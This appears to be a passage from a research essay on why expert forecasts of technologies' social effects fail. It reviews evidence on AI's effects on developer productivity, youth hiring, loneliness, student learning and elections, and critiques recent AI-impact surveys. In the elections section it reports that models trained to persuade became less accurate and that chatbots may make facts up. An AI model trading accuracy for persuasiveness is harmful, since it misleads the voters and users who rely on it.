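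Experts can also share a mistake because they share an obvious line of reasoning. Communication and travel have grown together, although the obvious prediction is that people who can talk at a distance will travel less. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* calls this prediction consistently wrong for about two centuries, even though many of the people who made it were very knowledgeable. A person who works from home saves a journey to the office but may make more trips to see clients and family. Similarly, supporters and opponents of railways both expected them to replace horses, but horses were needed to carry goods to the station, and their number in Britain kept growing until 1905.

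The comparison with travel is less conclusive than it sounds, because people also became richer over those two centuries, which would have increased travel anyway, and the telephone may have prevented some journeys. But the forecasters who agreed that travel would fall were wrong about the total, and asking more people who reasoned the same way would not have corrected the error.

### Who answers, and what they gain

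The organisers of the 2009–10 canvassing hand-picked many of the people they invited, and some respondents worked for IBM, Google or Microsoft, according to Live Science. Others came from universities, government bodies and consultancies. Anderson and Rainie quote a wireless industry consultant, a market researcher and the editor of a technology publisher, among others. The respondents knew a lot about the internet, but the question was about human intelligence, which psychologists and education researchers study. The majority view in the canvassing may not have been the majority view among those specialists.

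The gap between the regulars and the newer recruits suggests that the result depends on who is invited. If asking people who have answered before can change it by several points, inviting a different profession could presumably change it more. The percentages are easier to remember than Anderson and Rainie's clear statement that the respondents had selected themselves and did not represent internet experts in general.

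Some respondents also had a reason to promise benefits. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, wrote that Google would make people more informed and might let a brilliant farm worker in China or India realise their full potential. Carr had an interest in the opposite view, and joked that he felt "compelled to agree with myself". These interests don't make either of them wrong. Journalists and reformers had less to gain from selling telephones than Bell did, but their forecast that the telephone would defeat crime was worse than his.

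Experts are also selected in a less visible way. Someone who thinks a technology will hardly matter is unlikely to spend a career studying it, so the people who become known as experts on its social effects probably expect large effects, good or bad. If the true effect is small, as television's effect on children's test scores often seems to have been, a canvassing of experts may include few people inclined to say so.

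### Why each new medium starts the research again

Warnings can bring researchers money and attention, just as promises can bring companies customers. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a recurring cycle in which public worry about a new medium leads to research that arrives too late to help.

The cycle begins when children spend more time on a technology and adults link it to a social change that already worries them. Politicians gain from taking up the worry but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists treat the technology as entirely new and have no general theory of how media affect children, so they start with the same basic questions that researchers asked about the previous medium. Good evidence takes years, and before it can guide policy, another technology becomes popular and the cycle starts again.

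In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Worry about radio had grown with its audience, as the number of radios Americans owned rose from about 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. That worry has now almost disappeared. Orben suggests that many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to radio dramas instead of using their phones.

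The case of television shows that evidence can have little influence on a worried public. British researchers had found that television neither made children more aggressive nor dominated their lives. An American task force nevertheless concluded that television violence was a major contributor to violence in society. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned doctors not to play down television's effects just because the literature lacked statistically validated research.

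If Orben is right, early agreement about a new medium often reflects a shared worry more than accumulated knowledge. The cycle also suggests that expert opinion can appear to reverse when researchers change subjects. They may move on from radio to television without ever establishing that radio is harmless, and radio then looks less harmful by comparison.

But a cycle of worry doesn't show that the worries are false, so it is a poor reason to dismiss concern about a new medium. Critics were right that American television reduced political participation, at least in off-year elections, and a false alarm about radio is weak evidence about a phone that a child can use in bed. The amount of use has also changed. American children reported spending about 10 hours a week with media in 1934, while British children spent 20.5 hours a week online in 2019. Orben's argument is still a good reason to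 ask what researchers learned about the previous medium.

### Nobody has counted the forecasts that held

We can't estimate how often experts get the sign wrong from the famous reversals, because people remember them for being reversals. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, noticed similar selection in writing about forecasts in general. Authors list a few old predictions that look prescient or a few that failed badly, depending on whether they think long-range forecasting is possible.

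Remembered forecasts can make experts seem wrong about the sign of a technology's social effects more often than they are, because wrong forecasts make better stories. Writers published few articles about how the telephone helped people call the fire brigade, because everyone expected it to. If experts made 1,000 forecasts and got the sign wrong in 10, writers might remember 8 of those 10 and only 12 of the 990 that were right. A reader who collected all the remembered cases would find the wrong sign in 8 of 20, or 40%, although the true rate was 1%.

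Some of the failed expert forecasts that people remember were never made. In a well-known memo from 1876, the telegraph company Western Union supposedly dismissed the telephone as "hardly more than a toy". Wondermark's *True Stuff* reports no trace of the text in newspapers up to 1900 or in other documents up to 1950. The memo's supposed recipient, described as Western Union's president, was then a lawyer for a group of railway companies and did not join Western Union's board until 1881. Somebody made the memo up, and it spread because it fitted what people already believed about experts.

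One remedy is to collect and score every forecast from some period, as Wise tried to do. Muehlhauser looked for large collections of this kind and found it hard to learn much from them, because many forecasts were too vague to score and the outcomes of others were difficult to establish. Forecasts of social effects are often even vaguer. "Television will strengthen the home", for example, doesn't specify an outcome that anyone could check.

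Medicine offers a rough comparison, because researchers there go back and test what specialists already believe. In Herrera-Perez and colleagues' review, about a quarter of the trials of established practices went against the practice. Doctors had widely adopted those practices, often with some evidence behind them, so professional agreement still left a substantial chance of error.

In most of the medical examples, the expected benefit came closer to disappearing than to turning into harm, so they don't imply that a quarter of forecasts about technology will reverse. Researchers also tend to test practices that they have some reason to doubt, which raises the rate of reversals. However, doctors usually agree in advance that survival or pain is what matters, and they can often run a randomised trial. Experts who forecast a technology's social effects seldom have either advantage, so there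 is little reason to expect their agreement to be more reliable than doctors'.

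## Which early findings about AI's social effects have already changed direction?

Researchers have begun to test early expectations about how AI affects programmers, junior staff, lonely people, pupils and voters. The effect on programmers' speed is the most likely to have changed sign, from a slowdown in early 2025 to a probable speed-up a year later. In the other four cases, early and later findings differ mainly because researchers measured different outcomes or people used the tools differently.

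### Programmers' speed

Before 2025, most studies suggested that AI made programmers faster. In one experiment, developers who built a very basic web server with AI's help were 56% faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that this task was unlike most software work and probably resembled examples in the AI's training data. Studies of real workplaces found that output rose by 14% to 51%, but they used measures like lines of code, which can increase without developers getting more done.

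Becker and colleagues work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and they designed a trial to avoid both problems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The researchers measured

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

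so a negative S means that AI saved time. The developers had defined each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Academic economists expected AI to cut task times by 39%, machine learning experts expected 38%, and the developers themselves expected 24%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, though the data were compatible with anything from 2% to 39% longer. Even after finishing, the developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

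The experts had read a detailed description of the trial before they answered, so vague wording can't explain their mistake. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because if AI had saved these developers 5% of their time, a trial this precise would show a significant slowdown only about once in 200 attempts.

The setting probably matters more. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers knew these projects very well, so AI could add little to their knowledge. Only 44% had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not rule out AI being useful in other settings, or later models speeding up the same developers.

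METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, and METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement.

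The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

A study can miss much of AI's benefit if developers hold back tasks that suit AI. For example, if AI saves no time on 70 of 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand, and 60% on the other 30, the average saving is 18%. If developers hold back 20 of those 30 tasks, the average saving on the remaining 80 is only 7.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some sign of this in METR's data. The saving was 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers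 had expected AI to help a lot. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason.

A rough comparison of the two trials suggests that the effect itself changed. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it for the original sixteen developers, and 0.82 times as long for the ten who returned, so the ratio fell by 31%. If the two estimates are independent, the data are compatible with a fall of 5% to 50%. The evidence that AI became more helpful to these developers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it now saves them time, though the six who didn't return may have differed from the ten who did.

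Both trials measured time per task, so a different outcome measure can't explain the change. Better tools probably can, since many developers switched during 2025 to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out whole tasks. But the developers had also gained more practice with AI, and METR's data can't separate the two explanations.

Later evidence suggests a larger speed-up but has no comparison group. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and asked AI models how long each change would have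 taken an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. Unless the models' estimates are far too high, some programmers now get much more done with AI.

Their teams may not benefit as much. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams' work, collected on 22,000 developers. Individual developers kept their gains, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change grew several times faster. Growth rates are a poor measure of the total added work, because a doubling from two minutes to four adds less than a 20% rise from five hours to six. But if a developer saves an hour and a colleague spends 90 extra minutes checking the result, the team loses 30 minutes.

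The experts' forecast had the wrong sign for experienced developers working on their own projects in early 2025, so the first trial counts as a true reversal. AI's effect on the same kind of work has probably become positive since then. It is still unclear whether the effect on whole teams is positive or negative, and neither trial covers the more capable agents of late 2026.

### Weaker workers and young workers

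The first workplace studies of chatbots gave hope that AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average, but novices resolved 34% more and the most experienced hardly improved. In a randomised experiment by Noy and Zhang that year, professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40% faster and wrote better texts, and the weaker writers gained most.

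Even then, AI did not always help weaker performers most. When Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser in 2023, owners whose businesses had been doing well benefited, while those who had been struggling did worse. Business owners have to choose which advice to follow, whereas a support agent has less need to do that when the assistant suggests the next reply.

These studies measured how well people did their work, while more recent studies have examined whether young people get hired to do it. A tool that helps novices can still reduce how many of them a company needs. If ten novices handle two calls an hour each and AI makes them 34% faster, seven or eight of them can handle the same 20 calls. The company will keep all ten only if it has about a third more calls to answer, for example because cheaper support attracts more customers.

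Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for several million American workers up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. After November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. Relative to what it would have been with equal growth, employment in the exposed jobs was

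0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

or 19% lower. The same measure had shown a gap of 15% in July 2025.

Several details fit the idea that AI is partly responsible. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, so a general slump in those occupations is an unlikely explanation. The gap came from companies hiring fewer young people, as young workers did not leave their jobs at a higher rate. Young people's employment also fell most in occupations where people mainly use the chatbot Claude to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

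The evidence is weaker after accounting for education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for other differences between them.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
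| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three together | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for college degrees halves the gap, and the remaining gap could be zero. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, although exposed jobs were back to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have estimated what AI caused.

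The French evidence is similar on hiring but more reassuring on jobs. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the most tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs.

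Neither figure measures jobs lost. Fewer contracts also ended over this period, and a company that hires 100 fewer people while 100 fewer leave employs as many as before. People still trying to find work in such a market lose out. Total employment did not differ significantly between companies that reported using AI intensively and other companies.

In Sweden, economists found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones at the same employer (AlphaGalileo, *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*). This is stronger evidence than a comparison of whole occupations, because it rules out the explanation that employers with many exposed jobs were doing badly. The gap is also much smaller, though the data end in June 2025. The economists attributed the overall decline in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

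Canadian data give the least support to the idea that AI is to blame for weak youth employment. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Job growth was weaker for younger employees, but also for less educated ones, who are not the most exposed in the American data. The study could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. A newer Statistics Canada study, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, also found little evidence that AI caused the decline. Hiring of young people had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI too, which suggests a broader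 cause. However, the Bank of Canada has found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are having increasing trouble finding work.

The finding that AI helps weaker workers most has therefore not reversed. The later studies concern a different outcome and different people, since age doesn't determine skill, and a novice in a call centre can be 50. AI may well narrow the performance gap among employed people while making it harder for others to get a first job.

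DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, explains that AI can replace workers but can also raise productivity and so increase demand for labour. It concludes that studies can't yet determine whether AI raises or lowers total employment, partly because few firms have adopted it on a large scale. Firms may also take years to reorganise, as the productivity J-curve implies.

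### Companionship

People who talk to a chatbot for a few minutes tend to feel less lonely afterwards. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that a short conversation with an AI companion helped about as much as one with another person, and more than watching online videos. Over a week of daily conversations, participants felt less lonely after each session than before it.

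These experiments are good evidence of short-term relief, but they could not show whether someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year ends up with fewer friends.

A longer trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI was less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person used text or one of two voices, and was told to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Voice seemed to have some advantages over text at first, but these shrank among heavy users. By the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and saw less of other people.

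The trial randomly assigned which version of the chatbot people got and what they talked about, but participants chose how much to use it. As in the HomeNet study, something else could have made the heavier users lonelier. News reports could easily misstate the result as "a randomised trial found that heavy use makes people lonely". Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have felt without one.

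Surveys that compare users with non-users can't settle the question either. Suppose a student rates her loneliness at 7 out of 10 before talking to a chatbot and 6 afterwards, while a classmate who never uses one is at 3. The chatbot has helped the student, but a survey would still show that users are lonelier than non-users. The result would be the same if the chatbot had slowly raised her loneliness from 5 to 6 by taking up evenings she used to spend with friends.

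So the early finding has not reversed. The later trial covered longer use and more outcomes, but its evidence on heavy use is only correlational, so the sign of the long-term effect is still unknown. The effect may well be positive for a housebound widower and negative for a teenager who stops answering her friends' messages. To find out, researchers would have to offer AI companions to a random half of a group of lonely people, keep most of the other half from using them, and count how often both groups saw other people over the following year.

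### Learning

Hopes for AI in schools were at least as high as Sarnoff's had been for television. Sal Khan, whose Khan Academy was launching an AI tutor, said in 2023 that AI could bring "the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". He had in mind a patient personal tutor for every student, but many students instead got a chatbot that would do their homework.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). The students practised mathematics in class, some with only their books and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version designed to teach. The teaching version had instructions to guide students without giving away the answer, along with the correct solutions and teachers' hints. All the students then took an exam on the same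 material without AI.

| Tool during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot designed to teach | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences. If students without AI averaged 30 marks out of 100 on both the practice test and the exam, those with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 44 on the practice test and 25 on the exam.

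A school that looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots worked very well. The students who used the ordinary one didn't realize it had made them do worse in the exam. Many had just asked it for the answer. Like the programmers in METR's first trial, the students misjudged how AI had affected them.

The ordinary chatbot also got the problems right only about half the time. Better models would give students fewer wrong answers, but they could also do more harm to learning, because a student who can rely on the chatbot has even less reason to work out the problem herself.

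The tool's design seems to matter more. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, tested a carefully built tutor on 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic with the tutor at home and another in a class led by experienced teachers, in random order. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time.

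Harvard students may be unusually good at teaching themselves. They also took the test straight after the lesson, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered later. A World Bank trial in Nigeria found a benefit among secondary school students. Those who attended six weeks of after-school sessions, using a chatbot with a teacher's guidance, scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test than those who did not. However, the comparison group got no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time with a teacher.

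The effect on learning therefore depends on how the tool is designed and which outcome is measured. The ordinary chatbot appeared to help the Turkish students in practice but hurt their exam results. Both outcomes were measured within weeks, so the reversal isn't evidence that AI's effect changed over time. The teaching version's benefit in practice disappeared on the exam. Students in the other two trials did better than their comparison groups on a final test taken without AI, so the optimists may still be right about well-designed tutors. Whether AI helps or harms students overall is unsettled, because it depends on how many use such a tutor and how many just ask for the answer.

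### Elections

Warnings about AI and democracy were loudest before 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding national elections. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of nearly 1,500 experts. It also warned that AI had made convincing fake pictures and voices easy to produce. Later that month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.

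After the 2024 elections, most researchers found much less deceptive AI content than people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections that summer. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them, such as when candidates used AI to translate their own speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan thought most of the deceptive fakes could have been made cheaply without AI.

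These counts are good evidence that fake videos did not flood the elections. They are weaker evidence about votes, because nobody could observe the same elections without AI, and researchers could count only what they found, which would not have included private messages to family groups or conversations with chatbots. The feared effect of visible fakes on the 2024 results looks closest to a fade to zero. Some of the warnings may also have worked, since American regulators banned calls with cloned voices within weeks of the New Hampshire call.

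While these assessments were coming out, other researchers were studying a different danger, that chatbots might persuade people through ordinary argument. Before the 2024 American election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans discuss the candidates with a chatbot that favoured one of them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), they report that the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the effect earlier studies found for television-style campaign advertisements. The chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points.

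In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report a much larger set of experiments in Britain, with nearly 77,000 people and 19 AI models. The chatbots persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

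These experiments alone can't establish how much chatbots would change an election result, because the participants had agreed to talk to one about politics, which many voters would never do. If a conversation changes the vote of 2 people in 100, a campaign that gets 1% of a million voters to have one would change 200 votes. If the conversation takes place inside an assistant that 20% of those voters already consult, it would change 4,000, enough to decide a close race. Rival campaigns with equally good chatbots might also cancel out each other's effects.

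Whether a persuasive chatbot helps or harms democracy depends on what it is used for. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. A chatbot could leave people better informed about an election by giving them accurate facts, or do real damage by making facts up.

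The experiments measured persuasion in conversation, while the calm assessments of 2024 mostly counted fakes in circulation, so the experiments don't show that those assessments were wrong. Better models probably explain part of the growing concern, since larger models were somewhat more persuasive in the British experiments, but most of it comes from measuring a different outcome. A count of AI fakes from the American midterms of November 2026 can't settle the matter either. A better test would offer randomly chosen voters conversations with a political chatbot during a campaign, then check public records to see who voted. Those records don't show whom people voted for, so even that test would measure turnout better than persuasion. For now, it is unsettled whether AI's overall effect on elections is positive or negative.

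## Do current forecasts of AI's social effects have the same weaknesses?

Researchers have measured AI's social effects for only a few years, so claims about the next twenty years have to rely on forecasts. Several recent surveys ask experts how AI will affect society. Most repeat faults that made the old forecasts about the internet hard to interpret, although the more careful ones include outcomes that someone could later check.

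### The questions and the people who answered

In the second half of 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 members of the public and 1,013 American AI experts, drawn from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI's impact "on the U.S. over the next 20 years" to be positive and 15% expected it to be negative, compared with 17% and 35% of the public.

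An expert who thinks AI will improve medicine and damage elections can't answer this question without deciding which matters more. Of the experts, 84% expected AI to benefit medical care, but only 11% expected it to benefit elections, and 61% expected it to harm them.

Only about 12% of the experts on the list completed the survey. Of the respondents, 74% were men, 40% were students and two-thirds worked at universities. Among men, 63% expected a positive impact, compared with 36% of women. Weighting the two groups equally would lower the overall figure from 56% to about 50%. This shows how much a narrow majority can depend on who answers, though the 50% figure isn't more accurate, since men may well outnumber women among AI experts.

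Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the general public, and superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project.

In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel a question much like Pew's. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of the experts expected a positive impact, almost the same share as in Pew's earlier survey. But 42% of the institute's public sample also expected one, compared with 17% of Pew's. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but the institute's public sample also consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. A journalist comparing the two figures could easily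 mistake this difference in samples for a surge in optimism.

The panel's experts also expected some harm. 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. A majority of 56% or 57.5% on the overall impact is too small to be a consensus, so a later survey finding of 45% would be a modest shift rather than a reversal.

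Some of the panel's forecasts cover the size of AI's impact but not whether it will be good or bad. The institute's scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040 and another 35% chance of going higher. An expert who expects AI to cure most diseases and one who expects it to impoverish most workers could both choose level 9.

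In June and July 2026 the institute asked about outcomes that are easier to measure. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. But the forecasters expected average life satisfaction to barely change in either case.

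These conditional forecasts are much more useful than a vote for "positive", but their condition specifies what AI can do rather than who uses it. Many of the forecasters thought poverty and weak health systems, more than a lack of treatments, kept deaths from the three diseases high. The gap between the two scenarios is also not quite an estimate of how many lives AI would save, because rapid progress may be more likely in a peaceful and prosperous world, which would have fewer deaths anyway.

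The panel also predicted that in 2026 American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month. As with TikTok, part of that amount may only reflect the disadvantage of going without it while others still use it.

### Elon's canvassing and the survey on digital minds

Elon University, which once asked experts whether Google was making people stupid, now surveys them about AI. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports on a survey that received 386 responses to more than 4,000 invitations. 82% of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. They were divided on how satisfied "the majority of humans" would be with AI's influence over their lives. About 31% expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32% expected the opposite, and 33% expected equal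 amounts.

Satisfaction is at least an outcome, but people can be satisfied with something that harms them, and many respondents wrote that most people would passively accept AI's influence. Each respondent also answered for the period they had chosen in an earlier question, so the percentages combine forecasts for different periods.

According to the report's subtitle, experts "call for radical change". But the essay question was bound to produce calls for action, because it asked those who expected AI to become more important "what actions must we take right now". Respondents who thought society would adapt well without special measures had less to write about.

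The organisers also expanded the invitation list. They invited just over 2,000 people for *Being Human in 2035* (2025), Elon's previous canvassing on AI, and added about 2,000 more in the second half of 2025, so any change in opinion between the two reports could come from the newcomers. One respondent, Jamais Cascio, had earlier admitted overlooking the internet's effect on emotion and now writes that AI in its current form can weaken "every characteristic of human resilience". Cascio may have learned from the earlier mistake or may be overcorrecting for it.

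*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a more speculative survey, which asked 67 experts about digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience). The median estimates were a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. The experts disagreed about whether digital minds' welfare would be positive or negative on balance, but leaned slightly towards positive. Some thought people would design digital minds to have good lives, while others feared mistreatment or suffering during training.

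Whether the effects are good or bad matters a great deal here, because the median expert thought that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

### Checking for the old faults

The table compares the four projects on five faults of earlier forecasts.

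| Possible fault | Forecasting Research Institute | Pew Research Center | Anderson and Rainie | Caviola and Saad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No named outcome or group | Yes for overall impact; no for deaths, growth and life satisfaction | Yes for overall impact; less so for ten separate areas | Partly: satisfaction, but of "the majority of humans" | No: the welfare of digital minds |
| No stated adoption or design | Partly: some questions state the pace of AI progress, but not how people use AI | Yes | Yes | Partly: respondents assume a machine-learning system created by 2040 |
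| Agreement easily read as confidence | Yes for overall impact; less so where experts give probabilities | Yes | Yes | Less so: experts give probabilities |
| Narrow choice of experts | Less so: several professions, plus superforecasters | Yes: people from AI conferences | Partly: many fields, but only about one in ten answered | Yes: mostly people already interested in the subject |
| No later scoring | Planned, but hard for social effects | Hard: "positive" has no agreed measure | Hard: respondents chose different periods | Perhaps impossible: nobody can directly observe a computer's experience |

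Even the institute has confused agreement with probability. In 2025 it asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who was certain that progress would be moderate would have given the same answer if they expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out.

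The institute also plans to track whose forecasts prove accurate, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains. Forecasts of capability are much easier to check. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that one model had reached 3.1 hours. By contrast, nobody can score a forecast of AI's impact over 20 years until the 2040s.

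A forecast about people can be easy to score without predicting whether an effect will be good or bad. The panel's experts expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship by 2030 and 30% by 2040. A survey could check those figures, but it would not show whether the users were less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

### Most forecasts are about capability

A review by the research organisation RAND suggests that the problem goes well beyond these four projects. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. They find that most methods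 primarily forecast capability, and that fewer directly address deployment or social change.

Forecasters can therefore seem to disagree when they are predicting different things. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Even a forecast of social change may give only a date. "AI will transform the labour market by 2040" would be true whether wages doubled or halved.

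Small changes in wording can greatly change even forecasts of AI's capabilities. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the organisers asked instead about the full automation of labour, the median date for a 50% chance was 2116. Machines that outperformed people at every task should also be able to do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. Questions about social effects are usually vaguer, so the answers may be at least as sensitive to wording.

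Sarma and colleagues did not review the literature systematically, so their finding that most methods forecast capability is an informed judgement rather than a count. Language models also drafted most of their text under human supervision. But the finding fits the four projects above, in which the most precise and checkable answers tend to be about what AI will be able to do.

### Scoring a forecast from 2021

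In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about how AI might develop in each of the next five years. It is a small test of Wise's finding that predictions of a technology's effects are less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of that forecast's claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The grader had the impression that the technical claims were generally more accurate than those about broader social effects, but did not count the two kinds separately and spent only about an hour on the grading.

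Kokotajlo later went through the essay with the editor Clara Collier. The interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), allows a rough comparison.

| Claim in the 2021 essay | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI would get better answers by writing notes to itself and working in teams | Technology | Right |
| In 2025 AI agents would browse the web and run for long periods | Technology | Right, though developers did not train them on games as Kokotajlo had expected |
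| New factories would begin to ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Industry | Wrong |
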